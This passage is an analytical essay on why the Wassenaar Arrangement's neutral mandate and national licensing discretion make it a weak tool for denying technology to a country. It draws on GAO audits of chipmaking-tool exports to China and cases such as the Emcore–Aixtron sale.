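# Why the Wassenaar Arrangement is a weak instrument for denying technology to a country

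## What the Wassenaar Arrangement is and what technology denial would ask of it

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among 42 states on export controls. Its members agree on which weapons and which civil goods with military uses their companies may export only with a government licence. It began work in 1996 and is named after the suburb of The Hague where diplomats agreed in 1995 to set it up. The United States, Russia, Japan, India and every European Union state except Cyprus are members, but China is not.

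The Wassenaar Arrangement has a modest stated purpose, which is to increase openness about transfers of arms and sensitive goods and to reduce dangerous build-ups of weapons. Some governments now want export controls to keep a rival country from acquiring a whole class of technology, above all advanced semiconductors. The Arrangement is a weak instrument for this because of its rules, which make sense only to a reader who knows how export controls ordinarily work.

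### Licences, dual-use items and lists

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. The exporter applies before shipping, and officials grant or refuse the licence after weighing factors such as the destination, the item's sensitivity, the buyer's credentials and the declared use. Most goods need no licence. A control list identifies those that do, and here the term means a list that a group of governments has agreed on.

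A government can put a machine on its control list, license every sale of it, and still keep its promise to control it, because listing an item does not ban it.

A dual-use item is a good, a piece of software or a technology with both civil and military uses. "Technology" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023), a report for the US Congress, quotes J. Fred Bucy, president of Texas Instruments in the 1970s, who defined it as the know-how for designing and manufacturing a product, as distinct from the product itself. Manufacturing instructions can therefore need a licence, just as a machine can. The instructions may matter more to anyone trying to hold a country back, because a country that can build the machine no longer has to buy it.

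The Wassenaar lists are not part of a treaty. The Wassenaar Arrangement's Secretariat describes the decisions of the members, or "participating states", as "politically binding", so a government that ignores one breaks only a political commitment to its partners. The founding text, called the Initial Elements, provides for no inspectors or penalties. Each member's own law gives the list entries legal force, and a company that ships without a licence is accountable to its own government.

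The changes that members agreed in December 2025, for example, did not bind companies by themselves. Each government had to write them into its own rules, and when they take effect can differ from state to state, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page. The European Commission updated the EU's dual-use list to match only in September 2026, about nine months later, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

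Even the commitment to apply the lists is qualified. The Initial Elements, as printed in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), commit participating states to control "all items" on the lists. But Russia and Ukraine attached a footnote saying that they regard the list as a reference for identifying dual-use goods that could help a country develop or produce its own munitions. France shared the footnote until 2009, when it asked for its name to be removed.

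### From CoCom to Wassenaar

The Arrangement succeeded a very different body, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls from 1949. CoCom members could veto one another's sales of embargoed goods. Casey describes it as informal and largely hidden from public view. Its members included most NATO states, Japan and Australia, and they aimed their controls at the Soviet Union and its allies, China, and other communist states.

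After the Cold War, CoCom's members judged that an East-West committee no longer fitted the risks they faced. In November 1993 all 17 agreed to disband it, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. They had no successor ready, so each government kept applying CoCom's lists through its own national controls until the Wassenaar lists replaced them on 1 November 1996. For more than two and a half years, the allies therefore shared a list of controlled goods without CoCom's committee, and the Wassenaar Arrangement that followed was similar.

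CoCom's successor, called the "New Forum" for a while, admitted states in stages. Six countries that had cooperated with CoCom without being members, among them Sweden and Switzerland, joined CoCom's 17 members. Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and the Slovak Republic entered in September 1995, and in December these 28 governments agreed to establish the Arrangement. Argentina, South Korea and Romania joined at the first plenary meeting in April 1996. The members had to suspend that meeting because they could not reach consensus on everything. When they met again in July, Bulgaria and Ukraine joined, bringing the number of founders to 33, and the members adopted the Initial Elements.

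CoCom had existed to contain the Soviet Union. Russia, the largest Soviet successor state, joined the negotiations on the Wassenaar Arrangement before its founding text was final. The members adopted that text by consensus, so it contained nothing that Russia was unwilling to accept.

### The Arrangement today

Nine states have joined since 1996: Croatia, Estonia, India, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Mexico, Slovenia and South Africa. Only India has joined since the start of 2015. An applicant should make or export arms or industrial equipment, use the Wassenaar lists as a reference for its own controls, follow the main non-proliferation agreements and run an effective licensing system. Meeting these criteria does not guarantee membership, because admission, like other decisions, requires consensus.

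The main decision-making body is the Plenary, which includes all participating states. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page, it normally meets once a year, in December, under a chair that rotates annually. A General Working Group prepares policy questions for it, and an Experts Group prepares changes to the lists. Licensing and enforcement officials meet separately each year. A small Secretariat in Vienna supports this work but has no part in licensing. Since every decision needs consensus, any one of the 42 governments can keep an item off the lists.

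The Wassenaar Arrangement has two lists. The Munitions List has 22 categories of equipment designed for military use. The dual-use list has more than 1,000 items in nine categories, which run from special materials through electronics and computers to aerospace. Some dual-use items also appear in two annexes, the Sensitive List and the Very Sensitive List, and are subject to stricter reporting duties.

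The members' visible output is mostly revisions to these lists. The pandemic kept the Plenary from meeting between 2019 and late 2022, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022). It has met every year since. At the 29th meeting, on 3 and 4 December 2025, members revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They also reviewed pending membership applications. South Korea took the chair for 2026, and the next regular meeting was due in Vienna that December.

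At the same meeting, members removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems from the list, on the ground that they no longer had any military significance. So members keep a civil good on the list for its military use, not for its value to another country's industry.

The lists also have readers outside the membership. Molnár (2026), Head of the Arrangement's Secretariat, told the states that belong to the Arms Trade Treaty in *General Debate Statement* that the lists are "a public good" and that the Arrangement holds regular discussions with 45 non-member countries. A common catalogue is an achievement because it spares each government from having to work out for itself which lasers matter, and it lets a customs officer in one country and an exporter in another mean the same thing by an entry.

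### What technology denial means

Technology denial is the attempt to keep a chosen country from acquiring a class of technology, often for civil as well as military use. In Wassenaar documents, however, a "denial" is a single refused licence. A government may refuse hundreds of licences a year without attempting technology denial, if the refusals concern doubtful buyers in dozens of countries and honest buyers in those countries can still get the same goods.

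Casey finds that the United States has most often controlled exports to keep particular goods from particular foreign states, organisations or persons. That purpose includes denial, but also two other aims with different criteria for success.

One aim is to prevent the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them. Three other groups of supplier states work on this: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons, and the Missile Technology Control Regime. Brockmann's *The multilateral export control regimes* counts these three and Wassenaar as the four main regimes in the field. The three groups' controls target a kind of behaviour, not named countries. If a chemical plant gets its corrosion-resistant pumps and none of them ends up in a nerve-gas programme, the controls have worked.

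The other is Wassenaar's own aim of preventing "destabilising accumulations" of conventional arms. In 1998 the members adopted a paper of questions that officials should ask when judging such cases, including whether a state is buying more weapons than it is likely to need, whether it believes it needs them for self-defence, and whether there is a clear risk that it would use them offensively against another country. The answers depend on the buyer's circumstances and the quantity ordered, so officials could object to a tank sale to one state but not to another, or to an order for five hundred tanks but not fifty.

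A sale to a law-abiding civilian firm that is truthful about how it will use the goods still defeats a policy of denying technology to a country, because the country then has the technology.

Two kinds of product, chipmaking tools and AI chips, have given this distinction practical importance. Chipmaking tools are the machines used to make semiconductors. Lithography machines print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer, deposition machines lay down thin films of material, and etching machines cut the pattern into them. AI chips are advanced processors used to train and run AI models. Both are dual-use, since a factory can make chips for cars and for radars on the same equipment, and a data centre can serve a bank or an army. Suppose a commercial manufacturer in a rival country orders an etching machine for a line of memory chips. An official worried about nuclear weapons would probably approve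 the sale, and one worried about arms build-ups would look for a link to the military. An official charged with technology denial would refuse it because of what the factory could then make. The United States has adopted export controls in response to China's efforts to develop advanced chip manufacturing, as Casey recounts. The EU's update of September 2026 added some chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips to its own list, combining decisions taken in Wassenaar and two other regimes with further commitments that EU members had accepted within Wassenaar. Exporters in the EU therefore need a licence for these goods, but the listing does not determine who may buy them.

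### What denial needs from a group of suppliers

A country that is the only supplier of a technology can deny it to others without help. The United States was close to that position after the Second World War, when in some sectors nobody else made the goods. As other countries rebuilt their industries, Casey explains, American officials and firms began to worry that controls without partners would fail abroad and do harm at home, and by 1969 Congress was requiring the President to consider whether a good was available elsewhere before restricting it. If the buyer can get the item from someone else, the exporter who obeys the rule loses the sale and the buyer still gets the item. Any group of suppliers that wants to keep a technology from a country therefore has five needs.

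Technology denial requires the group to agree on a target. If two governments regard a country as a military rival and a third regards it as an important customer, they can share lists and hold meetings for years without denying that country anything. Agreeing on the country may not be enough. Governments that all distrust its army can still disagree about whether its car industry should have machines they would deny to the army, and technology denial often depends on that question.

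Supplier countries must also agree closely on which items to control, because a buyer will look for the supplier whose list has a gap. The buyer will also look for substitutes, such as an older model, spare parts for machines it already owns, or the know-how to build its own. A list meant to deny technology therefore has to cover what the target country's industry lacks, which may have little to do with whether a component has a military use of its own.

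Denial also requires the suppliers to agree to refuse licences to the target as a matter of course, and to settle any exceptions among themselves. A shared list only guarantees that an official in each capital will see the application. If officials in one capital approve nearly every application, the buyer can get the technology there.

Suppliers that decide case by case also need to learn of one another's refusals before they decide on the same order. A buyer turned down in one country can place the order in a second within days, and the official there may see only a routine application. A report that arrives after that official has approved the export may help in the next case, but it comes too late to stop the shipment.

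Finally, because members who know about a refusal are not obliged to respect it, the group needs a rule against undercutting, which means licensing an export that another member has refused. The temptation to undercut is strong, and it grows as more suppliers refuse. If three countries make a machine and two refuse to sell it, the buyer can only turn to the third. The refusals still set the buyer back somewhat if the third country's machine is slower or less precise, but if the machines are equally good, they do the buyer little harm and mainly shift the sale to another supplier. A weak no-undercut rule requires the second government to consult the first before granting the licence, and a strong one forbids the sale, but neither applies to suppliers outside the group.

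## A mandate that names no target

Suppliers that want to deny a technology must agree on whom to deny it to, but the Initial Elements name no country. In the paragraphs that set out the Arrangement's purposes, members promise not to direct it against any state, though the same paragraphs allow them to be concerned about a particular one.

### The purposes, paragraph by paragraph

The first paragraph of the Wassenaar Arrangement gives its aim as regional and international security through openness and responsibility in transfers, "thus preventing destabilising accumulations". Through their national policies, members will try to keep transfers from strengthening military capabilities that would undermine this aim, and to prevent goods sold for a harmless use from being diverted to support such capabilities.

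The Initial Elements do not define "destabilising". In 1998 members adopted a list of questions to help officials judge what counts as destabilising, and a few cover more than the number of weapons. These include whether a technology would give the buyer's armed forces a substantial advantage, whether the deal would lead to domestic production, and whether engineers could take the product apart and copy it. A government that wants to deny technology to a rival could make some use of these questions, but members described the paper as non-binding. The paper also deals with conventional weapons, and a rival's growing civil chip industry is not an accumulation of arms.

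In the second paragraph, members agree to complement the nuclear, chemical, biological and missile regimes without duplicating them, and to focus on transfers "where the risks are judged greatest". The paragraph does not specify who judges the risks.

The mandate's third paragraph comes nearest to naming a target. Members intend to cooperate more closely to keep weapons and sensitive dual-use goods from being acquired for military use when events in a region, or one state's conduct, give "cause for serious concern to the Participating States". A single country can therefore be the object of concern, but the text does not say whose concern counts. If the phrase means all the members together, the consensus rule applies, and any member can block the finding, including one that sells to the country in question or is that country. If it means only the members who are worried, the clause adds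 little, because governments need no permission to cooperate with one another. The founders wrote no procedure for deciding which reading applies, and they did not specify what closer cooperation would involve.

The two pledges that matter most for denial are in the fourth paragraph. Members promise not to aim the Arrangement at any country or bloc, and they also promise that it will not get in the way of "bona fide civil transactions" (good-faith sales for civil use). Members added that it would not interfere with a state's right under the United Nations Charter to acquire legitimate means of self-defence. Casey takes the civil pledge to mean that members were not using the Arrangement as part of a broader strategy to hold back a civilian economy.

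Both pledges concern the Arrangement rather than each member's own decisions, so a government that refuses a licence to a civil buyer on its own authority does not obviously break them. The members gave up using the Arrangement for that purpose.

In December 2001 the members did add a target of sorts, in a fifth paragraph of the Arrangement's statement of purposes that committed them to keeping arms and dual-use goods from terrorists. Terrorists were easier to agree on than a country, because no member had an interest in defending them.

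### Does a neutral text rule out denial?

The argument against the mandate is that technology denial needs an agreed target and the mandate names none, so the Arrangement supposedly cannot organise denial.

When several countries sell the same goods, they need to agree on a target to keep those goods from it. *Crunch Time for Control of Advanced Arms Exports*, Janne Nolan's article in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that the end of the Cold War had removed the perception of a common threat, and that the will to accept restraints was weak under economic pressure. Stephen Hadley, a former Pentagon official, told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the spread of weapons of mass destruction had largely replaced the Soviet Union as the central American concern. Perhaps six to twelve potentially hostile states were behind this problem. Allies will find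 it harder to agree on a dozen possible targets, each with its own trading partners, than on one.

Governments can agree on a target without writing it into a founding text. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States coordinated new export controls on Russia and Belarus with its allies and partners, and 37 countries soon committed to similar measures, as Casey recounts. They did not need to amend Wassenaar's founding text, the Initial Elements, a change that would have required Russia's consent.

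The text of the mandate names no target. Before the Wassenaar Arrangement existed, the Heritage Foundation's paper *Proliferation* proposed that Washington insist on listing Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea as prohibited destinations for sensitive items. According to Grimmett (2006), in *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls*, the United States wanted to target those four countries from the outset, but most of the other governments preferred a general objective of security and stability, with each member choosing its own targets.

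The Americans lost the argument over the wording, and the text stayed neutral, but they got part of what they wanted informally, through members' national policies. Lynn Davis, the US Under Secretary of State for Arms Control, announced in a January address, *The Wassenaar Arrangement* (1996), that all the participating countries had national policies to prevent transfers of arms, and of sensitive technologies for military purposes, to the same four states. She added that the United States had insisted on this and would keep insisting on it when it examined new applicants.

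Washington's leverage came from the admission process. According to Grimmett, American officials said in 1994 that they would oppose Russia's entry for as long as it kept selling weapons to Iran. Other CoCom members were unwilling to start the new body without Russia, so the matter remained unresolved until June 1995, when Russia agreed to make no new arms contracts with Iran and to sell it no nuclear reprocessing equipment. The published membership criteria mention no country, but they include "appropriate national policies", a phrase broad enough to cover the American condition. Washington could enforce that condition because admission required consensus.

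The evidence for what this informal target achieved comes mainly from Davis, who was presenting the new body to the public and had reason to stress its successes. Even so, she conceded that the United States still had "serious concerns" about European policy on high-technology sales to Iran. The most she could report was a growing recognition that some of this trade, even for civilian use, should not go on in secret. The Europeans had accepted a case for disclosing such sales, which falls well short of agreeing to refuse them.

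In December, Davis made a stronger claim. She told the press that all the members had common policies of not transferring arms or dual-use goods to Iran, and omitted January's reference to military purposes (Davis 1996, *Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Meeting*). The January version is probably the safer guide, because she qualified it and admitted the disagreement with Europe in the same speech.

The December remarks also show how hard it was to add a target country once the members had joined. Washington regarded Sudan as a threat because it supported international terrorism. At the Plenary, American officials explained this view, answered questions about their policy of selling Sudan no arms, and encouraged other governments to adopt the same policy. Those governments were already members, so Washington could no longer use admission as leverage.

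Members did take a common public position on Afghanistan at that meeting, confirming that none of them, as a matter of national policy, was supplying arms or ammunition to the parties to the conflict. The UN Security Council had just called on all states to end such supplies. In 2000 and 2001 members also backed the Council's efforts to stop arms reaching UNITA, a rebel movement in Angola. In 2003 they agreed to require licences for unlisted dual-use goods going to a military end-use in a country under a binding UN arms embargo, or under a regional embargo that the exporting state observes. Each time, the target came from a decision made outside the Arrangement. China can veto any Security Council embargo against itself. A regional embargo could cover a country that the Council cannot embargo, but the 2003 agreement would still apply only to military end-uses.

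The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group are also formally neutral, which is another reason to doubt that a neutral text leads to a failure of denial. Supplier governments set up the first after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and the second after Iraq used chemical weapons in its war with Iran. Each group responded to one country's conduct with rules that apply to any country. Davis grouped the Wassenaar Arrangement with them, as a body concerned with dangerous behaviour rather than particular states.

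The comparison shows that neutral rules can work in general, but it offers little support for using such rules to deny technology to a country. A neutral rule against helping anyone make nerve gas still covered Iraq, because Iraq was making nerve gas. If a commercial memory-chip factory in China makes the same chips for the same sort of customers as one in Germany, only the country differs, and a rule based on the country is not neutral. Members could try to define the difference by behaviour, for instance by restricting sales to states whose armed forces can draw freely on civil firms. Every member would have to accept that definition, and they would still have to reconcile it with the pledge on civil transactions.

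Members can share a target that the text does not name, and for a few years they apparently did, so the lack of a named target does not by itself show that the Arrangement is weak. The pledge not to impede bona fide civil transactions is a more serious obstacle, because it would still apply even if all 42 governments privately agreed on a target country.

### A cloud company orders AI chips

Suppose a cloud company in a rival state orders ten thousand AI chips. It rents computing power to banks, hospitals and film studios, has no military customers, and describes its business truthfully. The chips are on the exporting country's control list, so an official has to decide whether to license the sale.

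If the chips will only ever serve civil customers, nothing in the purposes clauses supports a refusal. The aim concerns military capabilities, the serious-concern clause covers military end-uses, and the sale is about as clear a bona fide civil transaction as there could be. Under the mandate, it does not matter that the order will make the rival richer or teach its engineers to run large data centres. The exporting government can still refuse, since it makes its own licensing decisions, but it could not cite the mandate when asking other members to refuse too.

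Now suppose that the rival's army could later use the chips without seizing them or moving them from the cloud company's racks. A defence contractor could open an ordinary account with the company, or the government could order the company to set capacity aside. In this case the mandate does give the official some grounds to act, because members undertake to guard against diversion.

The Initial Elements don't say how likely diversion must be to justify refusing a sale, so two officials can reach opposite decisions without clearly misreading the text. One may look for evidence about the particular company, such as past work for the army, find none and approve the sale. Another may reason that the army in that country can get at any data centre it wants, and refuse. That reasoning applies to every cloud company in the country, however honest, so it uses a clause about diversion to deny the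 country technology and leaves the pledge on civil transactions with almost nothing to protect.

An official who refuses an export can cite the experience that shaped the American position in the negotiations. Davis told reporters that before the Gulf War, Saddam Hussein had put goods with peaceful uses to military ones, which governments "discovered too late". An official who approves the export can answer that members would have had no reason to make a promise about civil trade if a mere possibility of military use were enough to justify refusal.

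Later agreements do not settle the dispute. In their 2003 agreement on unlisted goods, members let each state define "military end-use" for itself. As a guide, they suggested use with an item on that state's own munitions list. By that standard, training a missile's guidance software would presumably count, but running the army's payroll would not. It is unclear whether a system that helps staff officers plan supplies would count.

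In 2007 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed that judging how sensitive an export is remains "entirely within national responsibility". They suggested that officials might check before licensing that a buyer exists and has a genuine need for the goods. They also listed visits after delivery as an option, but noted that these are voluntary, cannot guarantee permanent safeguards, and are useful only for informing later licensing decisions. Visits would be even less useful for AI chips, because an inspector can count the chips in a hall but cannot tell from the count whose software ran on them last month.

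### Why members might want neutral wording

Naming target countries in the text would have made it harder to bring in members. Russia's entry was hard to arrange even with the condition about Iran kept in bilateral agreements, and if the targets had been listed publicly, every later applicant would have had to declare itself against particular countries. Broad membership puts more suppliers under the same control lists and gives members more information. When other governments refused to concentrate reporting on dangerous regions, the members settled on a global exchange, and Davis pointed out that the United States would receive everything a regional focus would have produced, and more.

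A larger group is less likely to agree on a target. Broad membership therefore mainly helps governments that want common lists and shared information, and is much less useful to those that want to deny technology to a particular country.

Neutral wording also makes controls easier to defend. A licence requirement for sales to every destination looks like a security measure, while one aimed at a single competitor is open to the charge that it protects the exporter's own industry. A chapter on the Arrangement in a WTO publication on export regulation cites the pledge on civil transactions and states that members apply their controls consistently with their other international obligations. Neutral wording also lets non-members copy the lists without joining a coalition against any country.

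Even China was once a potential partner. It was not among the four countries on the informal American list, and Grimmett reports that members kept it out of the Arrangement partly because of its arms exports to Iran and Pakistan. In 2005 the Arrangement included China in its outreach. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Transparency & Responsibility since 1996* page still includes the members' pledge not to target any state.

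The most interesting defence of neutrality as an aid to technology denial is that it gives cover to governments that will not name China. A government can add a chipmaking tool to its control list, describe the change as applying to all destinations, and then refuse mainly Chinese orders. The evidence is indirect. Casey notes that CoCom's secrecy let European governments deny their part in controls that might have caused trouble at home or retaliation from Moscow. Casey also notes that American rules covering foreign-made goods may shelter allies in a similar way today. Neutral wording could plausibly give governments the same protection when the controls are public.

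Leaving the target unnamed works best for a government acting alone. Two governments that both refuse to name China can each turn down Chinese orders. But if one starts approving them, the other cannot easily accuse it of breaking a common policy, because neither has admitted to having one.

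## Each state decides its own licences

A government that regards China as a rival can refuse every licence its companies request for sales to China, but no other member has to do the same. The Wassenaar Arrangement's Initial Elements make the decision to transfer or refuse an item the "sole responsibility" of each participating state. Members also follow their own laws and policies in carrying out any other measures they agree on, "on the basis of national discretion". The term "national discretion" has become the usual name for each state's sole power to grant or refuse a licence.

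### Controlling an item and refusing to sell it

It is easy to confuse the promise to control listed items with a promise to refuse them. Members made only the promise to control.

The Initial Elements state that the aim of controls is to prevent "unauthorised transfers or re-transfers". An export is authorised once a government licenses it, so a member can grant every application and still keep its promise.

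Members have committed to "maximum restraint" in exporting arms and sensitive dual-use goods to the places where the risks are greatest, particularly regions in conflict. This is the closest they come to promising to refuse exports. But they accepted the commitment "as a matter of national policy", so each government judges the risk for itself and has no reason for restraint if it sees no danger in a buyer.

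Russia and Ukraine have made a weaker promise to control the listed items. They treat the dual-use list only as a reference, so they appear to have kept some freedom over which entries to control at all. This has probably mattered little for chipmaking tools, because neither country was on the US Defense Department's 2002 list of the main suppliers of the controlled types, which named the United States, Japan, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

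The strictest-sounding duty applies to the Very Sensitive List. Members "will exert extreme vigilance" over these items by applying "national conditions and criteria". They put off discussing and comparing their practices until a later stage. Two governments could therefore both claim to have met this duty even if one refused all sales of an item to a country and the other only asked the buyer for an extra assurance.

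### What American auditors found in 2002

The fullest evidence on how national discretion worked for chipmaking tools comes from the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Senator Fred Thompson asked it how far China's chip industry had advanced, how the Wassenaar Arrangement had affected transfers of this equipment, and whether US policy had a sound basis.

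For GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), auditors spoke to more than 170 people from universities, companies and governments between February 2001 and January 2002. They toured chip factories in Shanghai and Tianjin and a research institute in Beijing, and held panels with companies in California, Taiwan and Beijing. They also analysed American licensing data and the Wassenaar Secretariat's records for 1996 to 2000, though they did not verify the Secretariat's records.

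GAO measured progress by feature size, the size of the components a factory can make on a chip. Smaller features allow more components on each chip. By this measure, China's lag behind the United States had fallen from between seven and ten years in 1986 to two years or less. The table gives GAO's figures in nanometres (billionths of a metre), and the last row comes from its 2008 follow-up. The final column converts the gap into generations of technology, using GAO's rule of thumb that each generation shrinks features by about 28%.

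| Year | China | United States | Approximate gap in generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5 |
| 1994–95 | 3,000 | 350 | 6.5 |
| 1997 | 800 | 250 | 3.5 |
| 1999 | 350 | 180 | 2 |
| 2001–02 | 180 | 130 | 1 |
| 2008 | 65 | 45 | 1 |

The gap was wider in the mid-1990s than in 1986, so nearly all the catching up happened after CoCom closed in 1994. The move from CoCom's veto to national discretion could explain this, but so could the joint ventures and foreign investment through which China quickly expanded its industry from 1995. Its eight newest large factories all had foreign partners or foreign money, and one belonged entirely to Motorola, an American company.

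The Defense Department disputed the 2001–02 figure. It pointed out that Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's most advanced chipmaker, had reported only 250 nanometres in November 2001, and it estimated that China was closer to two generations behind. GAO stood by its figure, which it had checked with SMIC's managers. Even by the Defense Department's estimate, China had closed most of the gap in under a decade.

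GAO concluded that the Arrangement had not affected China's ability to buy chipmaking tools, mainly because the United States was the only member concerned about those purchases. The other members agreed in principle that a government should refuse a licence for an item that was critical for military purposes and going to a state whose actions might undermine stability. They did not think chipmaking tools for China met this test.

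"Only member" is a strong claim, and GAO's account of its method mentions meetings with the American, Russian and Japanese missions to the Arrangement but not with the German, Dutch or Swedish ones, although companies in those three countries made some of the tools. The American departments that commented on a draft disagreed about the finding. The Commerce Department repeated it in its suggested wording and added that restricting these exports to China was therefore not a general objective of the Arrangement. The Defense Department wanted the sentence revised, arguing that the other supplier governments were always willing to discuss American concerns. GAO accepted that they would listen but kept the finding.

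The licensing decisions of European and Japanese authorities mostly support GAO. They were licensing exports to China of tools at least two generations more advanced than the level at which Wassenaar's controls began.

American authorities were doing the same. In the fiscal years 1997 to 2000, they approved 64.6% of applications to sell chipmaking equipment to China and 78.3% of those for materials. Not all the rest were refused, because officials could also return an application without a decision. They refused only 0.4% of the equipment by value. The written policy was to approve sales to China unless the goods would contribute directly and significantly to particular military abilities, such as anti-submarine warfare or air superiority.

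Senior US officials told GAO of an undocumented practice of keeping China's chip industry at least two generations behind. The Commerce, Defense and State Departments all denied that this was policy, although Commerce acknowledged in the same comments that it had limited certain exports to that level. Officials often attached conditions to licences, such as limits on the kinds of chips the buyer could make, but in five years American staff in China had not once checked how buyers were using chipmaking equipment. So even the United States, the one member that was worried, was not consistently trying to deny China the technology.

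The State Department objected that GAO had not identified any export by a member that was inconsistent with the Arrangement's purposes. GAO replied that members reported too little for anyone to tell, and added that each state decides for itself whether an export is contrary to those purposes. If so, members will rarely be able to show that a licensed sale breached the Arrangement.

The State Department also argued that without any controls China would have bought better equipment sooner and used it more freely. GAO declined to speculate on this. The argument is plausible because refusals, delays and licence conditions all hinder a buyer to some degree, but neither side measured how much.

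### Orders that went to Germany and Sweden

GAO asked American equipment makers for examples of sales they had lost to foreign competitors because of licensing. The makers gave six, and GAO could verify two.

In May 1998 the Commerce Department refused to let Emcore, a New Jersey company, sell a metal organic chemical vapour deposition machine to the Hebei Semiconductor Research Institute. These machines can make compound semiconductors for missiles and satellites, and American officials feared that the institute would divert this one to military use. The institute bought an equivalent machine from Aixtron, a German company. Washington formally protested to the German government several times over the issue. But it could not accuse Germany of breaking a Wassenaar rule, because one member's refusal does not oblige another to refuse.

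In 2001 a Californian company, ETEC, had an order from SMIC for a machine that draws the patterns on masks, the templates that lithography machines use to print circuits. The American licence was slow to arrive, so SMIC cancelled the order and bought from Micronic in Sweden. The Swedish sale was not an undercut, because Washington had not refused ETEC a licence. The Commerce Department later approved the sale of a more advanced ETEC machine to SMIC, so American officials evidently had no lasting objection to SMIC owning such equipment.

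Only two cases were verified, and both came from companies with an interest in looser controls. But GAO found other signs of the same pattern. Institutes in Beijing and Nanjing had German-made deposition machines, although the US government had determined that exports of chipmaking equipment to either would harm American security. US policy was itself inconsistent, because Washington had licensed equipment with similar capabilities for other Chinese buyers.

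The auditors also saw arsine and phosphine, two gases used in chipmaking, at the Beijing institute. The United States had refused to let the institute buy them. An official there said that European and Japanese companies supplied them. GAO did not verify this, and it noted that the Commerce Department had charged a company with illegally exporting chemicals to China, including these two. The gases may therefore have come from a supplier licensed by another member or from an illegal American shipment, so they are weak evidence of how members use their discretion over licences.

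### The follow-up in 2008

The Defense Department had predicted that China's commercial chipmaking would match the state of the art by 2008 if trends continued. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) found that China was still about one generation, or one to two years, behind the United States. China's SMIC could make chips with 65-nanometre features, while American companies had reached 45 nanometres. Both countries had advanced at roughly the same pace since 2002.

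SMIC's best production lines were also unusual for China. In 2006, 82% of the country's capacity made chips that were four to seven generations old, and only about 7% of its output was within one generation of the best. China still depended on foreign machines, spending about $1.6 billion on them that year, nearly 97% of its total spending on chipmaking equipment. Chinese suppliers sold equipment worth $56 million, more than double the 2003 figure, but none made lithography machines.

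A country that imports 97% of its chipmaking tools is vulnerable if its suppliers act together, but the Arrangement did not require them to. GAO observed that when the United States refused to license a tool for China, other members remained free to sell the same item. The duty of extreme vigilance did not help, because it applied to the Very Sensitive List, which contained no chipmaking equipment. Even the Sensitive List included only one type, the metal organic chemical vapour deposition machines that Emcore had tried to sell.

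American policy had meanwhile become somewhat more open. Between fiscal years 2002 and 2007 the Commerce Department approved 1,466 licences for chipmaking equipment and materials going to China. In 2007 it began to let a few pre-screened Chinese buyers receive some of these goods without a licence for each sale. That December IBM agreed to let SMIC use its 45-nanometre technology to make mobile phone chips. Because American companies were supplying both machines and know-how, it is hard to blame China's progress in these years on permissive officials in Europe or Japan.

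### The machine tool figures

*Wassenaar Failure*, an undated opinion column in American Machinist, describes a much sharper contrast for machine tools. According to the column, the US government refused nearly 50% of licence applications for Chinese buyers in the mid to late 1990s, while nearly 100% of European applications succeeded. The columnist was concerned mainly with five-axis machines, which can cut complicated metal shapes, and complained that the Defense Department would block the sale of a machine identical to one the same customer had bought a year earlier.

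The column cites no data for either percentage. It ends with an appeal to readers to send it to their congressman and gives a contact address at a machine tool trade association, so the writer was campaigning for an industry that wanted more licences.

GAO's figures for chipmaking equipment allow a rough check of the American half of the claim. GAO reported that officials approved 64.6% of those applications, so they refused or returned at most 35.4%. A figure near 50% for machine tools is possible, especially if the columnist counted returned applications as refusals. But GAO also found that refusals made up a tiny share of chipmaking equipment by value, so the same policy can look severe when measured by number of applications and lenient when measured by value.

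The European figure is harder to test. GAO found that European authorities licensed advanced chipmaking tools for China, which makes a high approval rate for machine tools believable but does not support any particular number. Approval rates also leave out sales for which companies never sought a licence because they expected a refusal. The columnist also says that national discretion made the State Department reluctant to complain to European governments, but Washington repeatedly complained to Germany about deposition machines. American officials were probably stricter than European ones on machine tools, but neither percentage is reliable enough to show by how much.

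### Did discretion cause these sales?

National discretion made the German and Swedish sales permissible. Whether it caused them depends on what would have happened under another rule.

Each government is free to approve or refuse exports under its own law. If the other suppliers had shared Washington's view of China, they could have refused Chinese orders, much as many governments restricted exports to Russia in 2022.

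Taking away each government's discretion over licences would have been difficult while members still disagreed about the danger. A government that saw no danger in these tools had little reason to let American officials decide what its companies could sell. If it had been obliged to follow American refusals, it could have resisted new list entries or pressed to remove old ones. Members were already relaxing the lists. GAO found that half of the proposals on chipmaking equipment and materials that they adopted from 1997 to 2000 loosened or removed controls, while a third added new ones. The Commerce Department attributed much of this to the age of the lists, inherited from the Cold War, and to rapid change in electronics.

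Members could easily agree to add controls because each still decided which exports to license. In 2000 the Defense Department obtained new Wassenaar entries for plasma etching machines and for one type of deposition equipment. European and Japanese governments accepted the entries while they were licensing advanced tools for China. They would probably have thought harder about the entries if accepting them had meant giving up sales.

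The Emcore case is the best evidence that national discretion had an effect of its own. The United States had refused a particular buyer a particular machine on military grounds, and a binding rule could have stopped the German sale even if Germany thought the risk small. The wider flow of tools is better explained by disagreement over China and Washington's own readiness to sell. Discretion made that disagreement easier to tolerate, because Germany could reject an American protest without having to defend its decision to the other members.

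### The list changes of 2025 and 2026

Members' views on chipmaking tools have since moved closer, at least on which tools to list. The EU update the European Commission announced in September 2026 took effect only on 20 November, almost a year after the December 2025 Plenary, according to *Check your material master*, a guide from AEB, which sells export-control software.

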